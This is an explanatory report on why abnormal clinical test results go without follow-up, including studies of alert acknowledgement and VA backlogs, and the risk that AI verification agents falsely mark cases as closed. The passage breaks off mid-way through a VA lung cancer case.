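# AI agents and the follow-up of clinical test results: missed results, false confirmation and what trust would require

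## What has to happen before a test result counts as followed up?

Following up a test result means doing what the result calls for, such as changing a drug, taking a biopsy or repeating a scan. One clinician orders the test, others perform and interpret it, and someone else, often in a different building, has to act on the result. Hospital computers record most of these steps, but a step can be marked as done even though the patient never gets the care. Safety bodies in Britain and the United States have warned about this problem for about two decades. Developers are now building artificial intelligence (AI) systems to search for such results, send them to a clinician and check whether anyone has followed them up.

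Clinicians describe the process as a loop, which is open while a test result still needs action and closed once that action has been taken and recorded. The Joint Commission's *Advancing safety with closed-loop communication of test results* (2019), a bulletin from a body that accredits American hospitals, defines closed-loop communication as every result being "sent, received, acknowledged, and acted upon without failure". An acknowledgement by itself shows only that someone received or opened a message, not that anyone acted on the result.

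### A lung nodule in the emergency department

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. A doctor orders a chest CT to look for a blood clot in the lungs. A first reading rules out a clot, and the patient goes home that evening. The next morning a radiologist signs the final report. It confirms that there is no clot and adds, near the end, that the right lung has a small nodule and that the patient should have another CT in three months.

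The nodule is an incidental finding, an abnormality found on a test done for another reason. According to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, radiologists find nodules on about a quarter of all chest CTs, and only about 5% of nodules are malignant. A single scan often can't show whether a nodule is malignant. For a part-solid nodule (a hazy patch with a denser core) whose core measures more than 6 mm, the review recommends a second CT after three to six months. Some nodules caused by inflammation disappear in as little as three months, while growth of 1.5 mm or more between scans is a reason to investigate further. Five-year survival is roughly 65% for early-stage lung cancer and 10% for late-stage disease, so the second scan matters a good deal for the few patients who have cancer.

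### From the first order to the second scan

Nine steps lead from the first order to a closed loop.

| Step | Who acts | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Emergency doctor | An order for a chest CT |
| Test | Radiographer | Images, and an order status of "completed" |
| Result | Radiologist | A signed report |
| Routing | Software or radiology staff | A log entry naming the person or queue |
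| Receipt | The receiving computer, or a receptionist for paper | A delivery entry or a signature |
| Reading | Emergency doctor or family doctor | A mark that someone opened or reviewed the report |
| Decision | The clinician responsible for the patient | A note, a referral or an order for the second CT |
| Telling the patient | Clinician, nurse or office staff | A note of a call, a letter, or a release to an online portal |
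| Completed follow-up | Scheduler, patient and radiographer | A second set of images, dated about three months later |

By the time the radiologist signs the report, the order, the test and the result are all complete. The hospital's software may list nothing outstanding for this patient, because nobody has ordered the second scan yet. That scan is mentioned only in one sentence of a report about blood clots.

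Routing means deciding which person or queue should receive a result and sending it there. Results usually go to the clinician who ordered the test, but this works badly in emergency care because the doctor may be off shift and the patient has left. Emergency physicians also concentrate on immediate threats to life, and the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2023) notes that they are less involved in follow-up care than other specialists. The hospital can also inform the family doctor through a discharge summary. In England, *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* (2025), from the national safety investigator HSSIB, describes the follow-up information in these summaries as often delayed, incomplete or absent. The nodule patient's summary may have gone out the evening before the final report existed, in which case it would count as delivered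 even though it didn't mention the nodule.

Receipt and reading can go wrong in much the same way, as in a real case similar to the nodule example. HSIB's *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*, a 2019 investigation by HSSIB's predecessor, describes a 76-year-old woman who went to an English emergency department with chest pain in July 2017. A junior doctor looked at her chest X-ray and wrote "lung fields clear". Doctors treated her for a heart attack and discharged her six days later, with a summary that did not mention the X-ray. After another six days, a radiologist reported a 45 mm shadow that might be a mass in the right lung. A receptionist in the emergency department signed for the printed report. A consultant there reviewed it the next day, worked out that the woman had been a cardiology patient, and sent the cardiologist an email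 and a letter, copying the letter to her family doctor. Neither doctor received the letter. The cardiologist, just back from three weeks' leave to hundreds of emails, opened the one about her but later could not recall reading it. Her family doctor came across the report in October, when she arrived with new symptoms. She died the following January, though the hospital's own inquiry thought she was unlikely to have been fit for curative treatment even in July.

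The case produced a signature, a reviewed report, a saved letter and an opened email. All four records were accurate, but none showed that anyone had arranged the next test. When the radiologist checked the electronic record that autumn, the last step recorded was the emergency consultant's letter. The junior doctor's note is a separate hazard because emergency doctors often read images before a radiologist does, so a chart can contain both a normal reading and an abnormal report of the same scan.

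Who makes the decision also varies between hospitals. A safety lead at Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine asked about 120 emergency departments how they handled an X-ray with a possible lung cancer, and 29 replied. HSIB reports that 21 of them arranged the next steps themselves, four left this to radiology or the respiratory team, and four described a mixture. For the nodule patient, an emergency doctor might write "family doctor to arrange repeat CT" and regard the matter as settled, while the family doctor assumes that the hospital will book it, so the decision is recorded but nobody orders the scan.

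The patient is the one person present at every stage, and *Closing the loop in radiology* (Tsushima and Taketomi-Takahashi, 2026) proposes patients' access to their own reports as an extra layer of safety. US law already requires timely access. But releasing a report to a portal shows only that the patient could have read it, and reading may not be enough. *R18 Closed-Loop Diagnostics*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of a research programme it funded, reports that loops were closed less often after visits where patients read their notes than after visits where they did not. This comparison cannot show that reading did any harm, but it does make it hard to treat a record that the patient was informed as evidence that a scan was done.

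A correct order for the second CT can still lapse in the three months before the scan is due. Someone has to book an appointment, and the patient has to attend. Appointments can also run short. In the AHRQ programme's modelling, access to them became the limiting factor as the rate of completed follow-up rose. The order, the booking and the completed scan are separate entries in the record, and only the completed scan means the first result has been followed up. The scan also produces a new report, which may itself need follow-up.

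The scan may no longer be needed if older images turn up in which the nodule looks the same, or if the patient declines further tests after talking it over. The result then counts as followed up, provided that the responsible clinician made that decision and wrote down why. Without the written reason, other people can't tell a sound decision from a lapse. According to *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, more than 30% of Danish patients with a nodule had no follow-up chest CT after a year, yet among those without a scan who were still alive and free of cancer at that point, the later risk of lung cancer was below 1%. Clinicians presumably had good reason to omit some of those scans.

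### Laboratory, imaging and pathology results

The nodule is hard to track partly because it is recorded only in prose. Most laboratory results are numbers with a normal range, so simple software can flag a dangerous potassium level. The difficulty with these tests lies more in the number of people involved. *Routine failures in the process for blood testing*, a study of British general practice, describes a process that includes ordering the test, drawing the blood, dispatching the sample, passing on the result and starting follow-up. The process depends partly on staff without clinical training. Imaging results are written reports in which the recommendation may be a single sentence. Pathology results, from the examination of tissue or cells, are also mostly prose and commonly take days, so they are often pending at discharge, meaning they arrive after the patient has left the hospital.

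Urgency varies within all of these. A critical result may signal immediate danger to life, and staff must report it within a set time, usually by telephone. HSIB left critical and urgent results out of its main inquiry because a direct call makes them less likely to be missed. It concentrated on findings such as possible cancers, where a call is less likely. The Joint Commission acknowledges that its safety goal on critical results, which dates from 2005, does not necessarily cover "sub-critical" results, which staff often send without speaking to anyone. A nodule that needs a scan in three months belongs to this group. It doesn't prompt an urgent call, and by the time the scan is due, the people who saw the report have moved on to other patients.

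### What an AI agent could take on

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as reading records or placing orders. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) describes how agents go beyond conventional decision-support software by planning towards a goal, using tools and adapting to what they find. With the nodule patient, an agent might open the report, search for a later CT, find none, look up the family doctor and draft a message. Ardic considers human oversight a safeguard for clinical use, not a defining feature of an agent. Most of the evidence so far comes from technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with little testing in routine care.

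A hospital could give an agent any of three jobs, each with different risks. One is finding the results that need action. Since 2018, radiologists at Parkland Health, a public hospital system in Dallas, have inserted a template phrase into reports that call for follow-up. The phrase tags the report, and software sends tagged reports to a queue for staff who contact patients. *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that many recommendations were never tagged, so Parkland tried an AI agent as an additional check to find them. If such an agent overlooks a patient's nodule, the patient is no worse off than before the hospital had the agent, unless staff have stopped looking for themselves.

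Routing requires more, because the agent has to establish who is responsible for the patient today. The records are a poor guide to that. HSIB found that a hospital's administrative system may name a clinician who no longer looks after the patient, and that several teams may share a patient without agreeing on who is in charge. An agent that relies on the wrong field will send the nodule report to a clinician who isn't responsible for the patient and so may not act on it.

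The remaining job is verification. A verification agent is an AI agent that checks whether a loop is closed. For the nodule patient, it would look some months later for a completed chest CT more recent than the first, then either mark the case as closed or leave it on the list. This is the job in which a wrong "yes" takes a patient off the list, although it may look like the easiest because it is a search with a yes-or-no answer.

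### False confirmation

A false confirmation is any record or statement, by a person or a machine, that an open loop is closed. Unlike a missed alert, it removes the case from the lists that people check. If the emergency doctor overlooks an alert about the nodule, the record still shows the loop as open, so a later check can catch it. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to pass any abnormal result that stays unacknowledged beyond a set time to another clinician, and in the AHRQ programme's modelling, downstream safety nets of this general kind were essential for high closure rates. If someone instead marks the follow-up as complete, the loop is still open, but no escalation starts and nobody working through unfinished cases has a reason to open the chart. The opposite mistake, leaving a closed loop on the list, takes up a few minutes of a staff member's time and is usually discovered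 as soon as they look.

Ordinary record software already depends on such marks. In Elation Health's electronic record system, an order stays "Outstanding" until someone changes it to "Fulfilled", and a practice can set a reminder that appears if the change has not been made by a chosen date. If a staff member sees a chest CT report in the nodule patient's chart and marks the order for the second CT as fulfilled, without noticing that the report is from the first scan, the reminder will never appear. A verification agent that matched the wrong scan would also stop the reminder, and might repeat the error for every patient whose records had the same pattern.

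An acknowledgement becomes a false confirmation once a person or a program treats it as proof of follow-up, even if nobody has lied. The English hospital kept no monitored list of unresolved X-ray reports. If it had kept one and cleared each entry when the recipient opened the email, the woman's name would have been removed on the day the cardiologist clicked on the message.

In a case described in the Joint Commission's bulletin, a radiologist saw suspicious calcifications on a 47-year-old teacher's mammogram. The radiologist who made the follow-up calls worked from a printed list but had received only page one, and the teacher's name was on page two. The teacher understood that no call meant a normal result, and learned otherwise a year later, when she had stage 3 breast cancer. Nobody had recorded her follow-up as done, so her name was still on page two, where someone could have found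 it, whereas a false confirmation would have removed it.

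## How often are abnormal results missed, and what harm follows?

Published estimates of how often clinicians fail to follow up test results range from 1% to 75%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. *The safety implications of missed test results for hospitalised patients* (Callen, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 12 studies of hospital patients. The same group reviewed 19 studies of outpatients, all from the United States. Papers as recent as 2026 quote the hospital figures.

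| Setting | What researchers counted | Share without follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | Abnormal laboratory results | 6.8% to 62% |
| Outpatients | Abnormal imaging results | 1.0% to 35.7% |
| Hospital inpatients | Tests | 20% to 62% |
| Hospital inpatients | Patients | 1% to 22.9% |
| Emergency department | Tests | 1% to 75% |
| Emergency department | Patients | 0% to 16.5% |

The per-patient figures appear in *Failure to follow up on inpatient test results is common* (2011), a news summary from the American College of Physicians. The group's literature searches ended in 2010, when most American primary care practices still had no electronic records.

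### Why the ranges are so wide

At the low end of the outpatient range, 4 of 395 patients with imaging that suggested cancer had no recorded follow-up. At the high end, 125 of 202 abnormal glucose tests had none. Neither sample is large, and a doctor has a stronger reason to act at once on a possible tumour than on a raised blood sugar.

The rates also depend on whether a study counts patients or tests. A patient who has many tests has many chances of a miss, so the per-patient rates should be higher than the per-test rates if both measured the same thing. They are lower, presumably because the studies that counted patients defined a miss more narrowly. Callen and colleagues also looked for hospital studies of diagnostic tests in general, so a normal result that nobody reviewed could count as a failure.

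Studies also define follow-up differently. The outpatient review counted a failure when no clinician had documented any action, so it would include a case where a doctor phoned the patient but didn't record the call. In *Failure to follow up abnormal test results associated with cervical cancer*, a review of primary and outpatient care, 70% of the studies with a clear definition instead counted patients who did not attend the next appointment, and 30% looked for further testing in the electronic record. A patient who ignores three letters and a patient whose doctor never opened the report can therefore both be counted as the same kind of failure.

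Time limits also complicate comparisons between studies. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, a review of 17 studies, found that between 7.2% and 33% of abnormal screening mammograms lacked follow-up within three months, and between 27.3% and 71.6% lacked it at six months. In any one group of women the rate can only fall over time, because some come in late, so the higher six-month figures must come from studies that covered different women or used different definitions.

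### Measurements since 2020

Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger set of results in *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*. They ran software over about 6.2 million abnormal results from tests that can point to cancer, recorded from 2006 to 2019 in the Veterans Health Administration (VA), the US government's health system for military veterans. The software flagged a result as potentially missed if it found no suitable next step, such as a colonoscopy, a biopsy or a specialist visit, within a fixed time.

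| Abnormal result | Time allowed | Potentially missed (average across facilities) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood in urine (bladder cancer) | 60 days | 27.8% |
| Mammogram (breast cancer) | 60 days, or 7 months for lower-risk findings | 31.5% |
| Blood in stool (colorectal cancer) | 60 days | 55.5% |
| Iron-deficiency anaemia (colorectal cancer) | 60 days | 56.0% |
| Raised alpha-fetoprotein, a blood marker (liver cancer) | 60 days | 24.7% |
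| Suspicious chest X-ray or CT (lung cancer) | 30 days | 45.4% |

These rates are probably too high. In earlier checks of the software, 56% to 82% of the charts it flagged were real misses. If that accuracy held across the whole system, the lung figure would drop to between 25% and 37%. The averages also give a small clinic the same weight as a large hospital. The 30-day limit for chest images also counts some patients as missed when their care is on schedule. For example, if a radiologist had flagged the nodule patient's CT as suspicious, a plan to repeat the scan at three months, with nothing else in between, would have counted as a miss.

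Even with generous corrections, the rates are high for a health system with a long-established electronic record and a national policy on following up results. They also show little lasting improvement. For most of the tests, the rate fell in the early 2010s, while the VA spent about $2 billion reorganising primary care into coordinated teams, and then rose again. Some of the later rise may come from veterans whose follow-up outside the VA did not appear in its records. The lung figure hardly changed for most of the 14 years.

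Smaller studies elsewhere report rates of the same order. *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes a trial of cancer-detection software in general practice, in which 30% of the comparison patients with an abnormal test still had no follow-up after 12 months. *Therapeutic turnaround times for common laboratory tests in a tertiary hospital* tracked 418 tests at a Kenyan referral hospital in 2018 and found that the team that ordered the test never received a result in 62 cases. In 20 of those, the laboratory had finished the analysis, but nobody printed the result or the printout went missing.

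### Telling the patient

A practice can also receive a result and fail to tell the patient. AHRQ PSNet's *Frequency of failure to inform patients of clinically significant outpatient test results* (2009) summarises a study by Casalino and colleagues, who reviewed more than 5,400 patient records from 23 American primary care practices. The practices failed to inform the patient, or to record having done so, in 7.1% of cases, and the rate at individual practices ranged from 0% to 26%. Practices that mixed paper and electronic records did worse than those that used only one or the other, perhaps because staff had two places to check.

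The gap of 26 percentage points between practices suggests that office routine strongly affects how often abnormal results are missed. The Hospitalist's *Outpatients Often Are Not Notified of Clinically Significant Test Results* lists the simple routines that Casalino and colleagues looked for, including telling patients about normal results as well as abnormal ones, and asking patients to call if they had heard nothing by a certain time. Either would have helped the teacher in the Joint Commission's case, who took a year of silence to mean that her mammogram was normal. The study included only practices that agreed to take part, so the average elsewhere may well be worse.

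### What mammography does differently

Follow-up of abnormal results can be nearly complete. AHRQ PSNet's *The need for closed-loop systems for management of abnormal test results* (2018) describes data that Zuccotti and colleagues gathered at a single institution, where more than 99% of abnormal mammograms received appropriate follow-up, compared with 91% of abnormal Pap smears (the cell test for cervical cancer).

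The form of the result is probably part of the explanation. Radiologists assign each mammogram to a numbered category, which largely determines what should happen next and how soon. Software can search for a category far more easily than for a sentence.

Responsibility for following up mammograms is also shared. Atlas, who co-authored a trial of follow-up reminders, explained in Cancer Health that US laws require radiologists, not just the ordering doctor, to follow up with patients whose results are abnormal. Some clinics add another check. AHRQ PSNet summarises a study in which primary care clinicians received paper reminders about abnormal mammograms. Of the clinicians who responded, 8% had not known about the result, and in 3% of cases there was no plan for follow-up.

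In a survey of primary care clinicians in New England, *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening* found that respondents rated support for following up breast results highest and support for following up cervical and lung results lowest.

Still, the 99% figure comes from one institution. The VA's average rate of potentially missed mammogram results was 31.5%, and the lowest three-month figure in the review of mammogram studies was 7.2%. Categories and legal duties seem to make near-complete follow-up possible, but a hospital has to build the lists and staff the phone calls to achieve it.

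### Results that arrive after the patient has gone home

Discharge is a weak point because the doctor who ordered the test stops looking after the patient before the result comes back. In *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (2005), Roy and colleagues followed 2,644 consecutive patients discharged from two academic hospitals. At discharge, 1,095 of them (41%) were still waiting for a total of 2,033 results. A physician reviewer judged 191 of these results (9.4%) potentially actionable, meaning they might call for a change in care.

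The researchers then asked the patients' doctors about 155 of those results and received 105 replies. In 65 of the 105 cases, or about 62%, the doctor had not known of the result. Later papers often repeat that percentage without mentioning that it is based on only 105 replies. Once the doctors saw the results, they also disagreed with the reviewer about many of them. Of the 65, they thought 24 needed action and 8 needed it urgently. Roy told Today's Hospitalist, in *The test results are in but the patient has gone home*, that many of the urgent ones were cultures that called for starting or changing an antibiotic. The less urgent ones included lung nodules found by accident.

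Family doctors often can't follow up on test results pending at discharge because they may not know about the tests. According to *Interventions to Improve Follow-Up of Laboratory Test Results Pending at Discharge* (2018), between 65% and 84% of discharge summaries lack information about pending tests, and hospital doctors speak directly with primary care doctors in at most a fifth of admissions.

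Recent work suggests that the problem persists. Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, surveyed 25 hospital paediatricians at one American children's hospital. Eleven said they had missed a result in the past year, and another eleven were unsure. Only three said it was always or often clear who was responsible for results that came back after discharge. *Pharmacist-led Transitions of Care Intervention to Address Infectious Disease Tests* reports that, before pharmacists began reviewing results at a community hospital, 69% of patients with pending infection tests were on appropriate treatment a week after discharge. The other 31% were on the wrong drug, on none when they needed one, or on one they could have stopped.

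### Why results go astray

Staff who handle results describe much the same confusion about who is responsible for them. For *Why Test Results Are Still Getting “Lost” to Follow-up*, Zimolzak, Shahid and colleagues interviewed 27 people, including clinicians, managers and laboratory staff, at 12 VA facilities in 2019 and early 2020. Seventeen raised problems with tests ordered by trainee doctors, who move to a new post every few weeks. At some sites, the result goes to the trainee who ordered the test, even after that trainee has left, and the supervising doctor is not notified.

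Fifteen people named incidental findings on scans. "No one owns secondary findings," one clinician said. Fourteen described weaknesses in the electronic record, chiefly that the VA had no backup system for tracking whether anyone had dealt with alerts about non-critical results. Twelve complained of out-of-date contact details for patients or clinicians. Fewer mentioned referrals to other facilities (seven), cover arrangements during absences (five) and results pending at discharge (four). A hospital doctor explained that once a patient goes home, "I'm no longer listed as the attending, I no longer get alerts." The alert then goes only to an intern, who has probably moved on.

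The counts measure staff concerns, which may differ from the most common failures, and the facilities had all volunteered for an improvement project. But most of the complaints involve a computer sending a result to someone who was the right recipient when the test was ordered but no longer is.

Several remedies that staff asked for already existed. The VA has a national policy on who must handle results after discharge, but some interviewees still wanted guidance on this. Only one of the 12 facilities automatically passed a trainee's unread results to another doctor. Tracking systems can also miss results. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* includes a VA investigation of a melanoma result that never reached the biopsy tracking system.

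### How much harm follows

Most missed results do no harm, but a few do serious harm. The clearest figures come from *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* (Li, Paoloni and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed a month of imaging reports from 2013 for patients whom an Australian emergency department had not admitted. Of 553 abnormal reports, 157 (28%) showed no sign that a clinician had seen them. Senior emergency doctors from another hospital judged 54 of these clinically significant. In 27 cases they thought harm was moderately likely if nobody acted, and in 21 of those, about 4% of all the abnormal reports, they expected the harm to be moderate or severe. One of the 21 described a 2.2 cm opacity in the left lung that might have been cancer.

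Missed results cause harm soonest when they involve infections. Krishnasamy and colleagues began their study after a team discharged a child without knowing that a urine culture was pending. The culture grew *E. coli*, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with a bloodstream infection that required intensive care, but recovered fully.

With cancer, the harm is slower and harder to measure. Rajan and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 38% of patients with lung cancer had a missed or delayed opportunity for follow-up before their diagnosis. *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* surveyed VA primary care clinicians and found that almost a third had, in the previous two weeks, seen at least one patient with a clinically important treatment delay caused by a missed result. Cancer was the most common delayed diagnosis. A delay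 does not always change the outcome. In the English case, the woman with the lung shadow may have been too ill for curative treatment from the start. Roy and colleagues could not determine whether the doctors' lack of awareness had harmed anyone.

Figures on deaths come mainly from malpractice claims and cover all kinds of diagnostic error. Physicians Insurance's *Closing the Loop on Test Results* cites an analysis of 350,000 American claims in which 41% of those about diagnostic error involved a death, compared with 24% of other claims. Claims over-represent severe injuries, because few people sue over a delay that did them no harm, so the 41% is a poor guide to the risk from a typical missed result. A study of 50 British and Irish negligence claims is more relevant, because the claims were about test-result systems in general practice. According to *Can patients contribute to enhancing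 the safety and effectiveness of test‐result follow‐up?*, the harm was avoidable in most of them.

Claims are more useful for showing where the process failed. *Misfiled Results*, from CRICO, the insurer for Harvard's hospitals and doctors, sorts 2,919 outpatient claims of missed or delayed diagnosis by step, though one claim can involve several steps. The claims come from CRICO's national database and date from 2011 to 2016.

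| Step that contributed to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Ordering the test | 31% |
| Interpreting the test | 23% |
| Managing a referral | 21% |
| Doctor's follow-up with the patient | 18% |
| Patient's adherence to the follow-up plan | 17% |
| Getting the result to the doctor | 5% |

Failure to deliver the result contributed to only 1 claim in 20. Problems with the doctor's follow-up with the patient, with referrals and with the patient's adherence to the plan each contributed more than three times as often. CRICO's own 175 cases show a similar gap, with delivery a factor in 4% and the doctor's follow-up a factor in 21%. Even perfect delivery of results would not prevent most of these failures.

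## Does an acknowledged alert mean that someone has acted?

An abnormal result is only slightly more likely to get follow-up if a clinician has opened the alert about it. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) measured the difference at the VA medical center in Houston and its five satellite clinics, where an electronic record sent abnormal reports straight to clinicians. Between November 2007 and June 2008, radiologists flagged 1,196 of 123,638 outpatient imaging studies (about 1%) as needing action. Four weeks after the alerts went out, 92 of the flagged results (7.7%) still had no follow-up, although clinicians had opened the alerts for 71 of them.

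### How the researchers checked

At the VA, alerts appear in a window that opens whenever a clinician logs on or switches between patients' records. Clicking on an alert opens the report and removes the alert from the window. Clinicians can bypass the window, and in Houston an alert stayed there for only two weeks. The researchers' software counted an alert as acknowledged if any recipient clicked on it within those two weeks.

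A reviewer who did not know whether a clinician had opened the alert checked each patient's chart for a documented response, such as a call to the patient, a referral or an order for another test. If there was none, a second investigator confirmed this and then telephoned the clinician who had ordered the test, or the patient's primary care provider if that clinician was unavailable.

The reviewer found no response in 131 charts. On a second look, the investigators decided that there was no point in calling about 20 of these, for example because the patient was already under treatment for the condition or had died. The calls cleared another 19, which left the 92.

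This test of follow-up was lenient because it counted an order for a second scan whether or not the patient ever had the scan, and nobody telephoned to check charts that did contain a response. Some of the 1,104 results that passed probably still lacked complete follow-up.

### Opened and unopened alerts

Clinicians opened 979 of the alerts and left 217 (18.1%) unopened. Follow-up was missing for 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones. If opening an alert made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five (p=0.2). A rough 95% confidence interval from the same counts ranges from a missed follow-up rate 2 percentage points higher for opened alerts to one nearly 7 points lower. Opening an alert may therefore have a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

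The gap is small partly because clinicians often learn of a result without opening the alert. Trainees left 49% of their alerts unopened, compared with 14% for fully qualified physicians, probably because trainees worked in the clinic for at most a day every two weeks. Yet 74 of the trainees' 94 unopened alerts had a documented response. The trainee responded without opening the alert in 34 cases, and another clinician responded in the other 40.

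Clinicians also opened many alerts and then did not follow up. They opened 87% of alerts about X-rays and 78% of those about CT scans, but 9.1% of the X-ray results went without follow-up, compared with 5.4% of the CT results. A manager judging by acknowledgement rates would have wrongly concluded that X-ray results were followed up more reliably.

About two-thirds of the 92 missed results raised suspicion of a new cancer, and half were abnormal chest X-rays. The researchers urged the clinicians they called to act, and a week later the clinicians had acted in 46 cases. Nine months after the original tests, 26 of the patients had a new diagnosis, 11 of them with cancer. Two had died of the condition the image had shown. Many of the other patients had further tests with normal or stable findings. Because the researchers stepped in after four weeks, nobody knows how long the delays would otherwise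 have lasted.

### A second recipient and a phone call

When a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered a test, the Houston system sent a second alert to the patient's primary care provider as a safeguard. Of the 607 results that went to two people, 53 (8.7%) had no follow-up, compared with 39 (6.6%) of the 589 that went to one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p=0.17).

The researchers then adjusted for the type of scan, the ordering clinician's role and specialty, whether the radiologist had also phoned, and whether the patient had gone into hospital. After adjustment, the odds of no follow-up were about twice as high when an alert had a second recipient (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a tripling of the odds. The unadjusted counts give an odds ratio of only about 1.35, so the finding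 depends heavily on the adjustment.

Alerts with two recipients went unopened twice as often as alerts with one (24% compared with 12%), even though either recipient could acknowledge them. If two people each ignored 12% of their alerts independently, both would ignore the same alert less than 2% of the time.

Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with the result. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that someone else was responsible. This is diluted responsibility, in which each person does less because somebody else has the same message.

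The comparison has a weakness, though, because the system added a second recipient only when two clinicians already shared the patient. Those results might have been missed just as often with a single alert.

A phone call from the radiologist was associated with much better follow-up. Of the 206 results with an alert and a call, 3 were missed, compared with 84 of the 745 with an alert alone (adjusted odds ratio 0.12). But hospital policy required a call only for findings that were life-threatening or needed emergency treatment, and clinicians would have had strong reasons to act on those anyway. Calling about a small nodule might help, since the person who answers can say that the patient is under someone else's care, but there is no reason to expect an eightfold drop in the odds of a miss.

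### Two companion studies

In an earlier study of the Houston alerts, *Communication Outcomes of Critical Imaging Results in a Computerized Notification System*, the same research group (Singh, Arora and colleagues, 2007) followed 1,017 imaging alerts from the spring of 2006. Among patients who were not soon admitted to the hospital, 368 alerts went unacknowledged. Someone had responded anyway in 293 of these cases. Often this was the clinician who ordered the test, but in 65 cases the first response came only when the patient came in for a clinic visit, and in five the patient had called to ask.

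The researchers classed 45 results, 4% of all the alerts, as lost to follow-up. The clinicians they reached about these results remembered the patient but not the report. The 4% is almost certainly too low, because the researchers did not look at the 615 alerts that clinicians had acknowledged. If 7.3% of those had gone without follow-up, as in the later study, there would have been about 45 more misses.

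Laboratory results show a similar pattern. *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record* (Singh and Thomas, 2010) examined 1,163 alerts for four markedly abnormal results, including very high blood sugar readings and positive hepatitis C tests. Of these alerts, 6.8% had no timely follow-up within 30 days. The odds of a missed follow-up were about seven times higher when the result pointed to a new diagnosis than when the patient's condition was already known.

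| Study | Alerts | Missed when opened | Missed when unopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues (2007), imaging | 1,017 | Not examined | 12.2% |
| Singh and colleagues (2009), imaging | 1,196 | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Singh and Thomas (2010), laboratory | 1,163 | 6.4% | 10.1% |

Opening an alert probably helps a little. Neither of the two later studies found a statistically significant difference in miss rates between opened and unopened alerts, but both found a lower rate for opened ones. Combining their counts gives miss rates of 6.8% for opened alerts and 9.8% for unopened alerts, a borderline significant difference.

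The two imaging studies have different findings on whether alerting a second clinician helps. Among the unacknowledged alerts of 2006, 9.4% of those sent to two clinicians were lost to follow-up, compared with 15.0% of those sent to one. This difference too could be chance (p=0.10), but it is in the opposite direction to the 2009 finding. In 52 cases the second clinician was the first to document a response. Copying in another clinician therefore sometimes prevents a missed result, and the evidence that it does net harm is thin. It is still a poor safeguard, because both recipients left many alerts unopened in the larger study.

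### Backlogs and overloaded inboxes

The number of alerts helps explain why acknowledging one may not mean that a clinician has acted on it. Clinicians in Houston received 20 to 60 alerts a day in 2006. Dark Daily's *Electronic Health Record Systems Plagued by Issue of ‘Alert Overload’* (2013) reports that 29.8% of VA primary care doctors in a 2010 survey said they had overlooked test results at least once despite being alerted to them.

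Clinicians in the VA's central Alabama health system received even more alerts, an average of 106 a day in 2017. That fell to 85 after managers cut mandatory alert types from 20 to 12, but alerts kept piling up. *View Alert Process Failures and the Impact on Patient Care* (2021), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, describes a backlog of 749,852 unaddressed alerts in May 2019. Inspectors found that nine clinicians had each held more than 5,000 unaddressed alerts at some point in the second half of that year, and one had 17,682.

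Some of the alerts belonged to clinicians who had left without naming a replacement. Support staff tried passing these to other clinicians, but the interim chief of staff stopped the practice after the recipients complained that they could not cope with two sets of alerts.

To reduce the backlog, managers required clinicians with more than 400 alerts to work weekends, and anyone who kept more than 500 for over 30 days could face a formal performance review. The backlog fell to 103,000 alerts by July 2019 and to 47,000 by November.

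The managers had not told clinicians which alerts to handle first or how to document what they did, and at first they ran no audits. The VA's older software lets clinicians delete alerts in bulk without dealing with the results. The inspectors did not establish how often this happened, but several staff members doubted that their colleagues had properly reviewed the alerts they cleared. A shrinking backlog therefore did not show whether clinicians had attended to hundreds of thousands of results or only cleared the alerts.

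VA OIG points out that clinicians can handle a result without opening its alert, so an unaddressed alert does not prove neglect either. The inspectors therefore reviewed patients' charts. In random samples of abnormal results, 88 of 225 patients had not been told about their laboratory result and 99 of 275 had not been told about their scan. Across the whole inspection, the inspectors referred 33 patients back to the health system because their care still needed attention.

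In one of the cases, a patient had a positive stool test for hidden blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer, in January 2019. The clinician received a reminder in May and acknowledged it in September, but did not order a colonoscopy. The health system ordered one in February 2020, after the inspectors raised the case.

Separate tracking lists can catch such patients, but often late. In five of the VA investigations covered by *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a tracking system detected a missed result only after the diagnosis had been delayed.

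### A bronchoscopy that nobody ordered

In a more recent case from Kansas, responsibility was diluted between two clinicians who both knew about the result. VA OIG's *Delayed Diagnosis and Treatment for a Patient’s Lung Cancer* (2025) describes a veteran whose screening CT showed a mass in the left lung in the summer of 2023. The primary care clinician told the patient the same day, ordered a PET scan at an outside hospital and asked a lung specialist for help.

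Hoping to save time, the specialist replied in writing instead of seeing the patient and recommended a bronchoscopy, a procedure to take tissue through the airways. The local VA hospitals could not do it. The primary care clinician was to order the procedure if the patient chose the Kansas City VA hospital, and the specialist was to order it if the patient preferred an outside hospital.

A nurse covering for a colleague called the patient and wrote that the patient "has process for getting Bronchoscope set up". The specialist read the note and thought the procedure had been scheduled. The primary care clinician read it and thought the specialist had placed the order. Neither looked for the order, and there wasn't one. The primary care clinician later suspected that the patient had not known what a bronchoscopy was.

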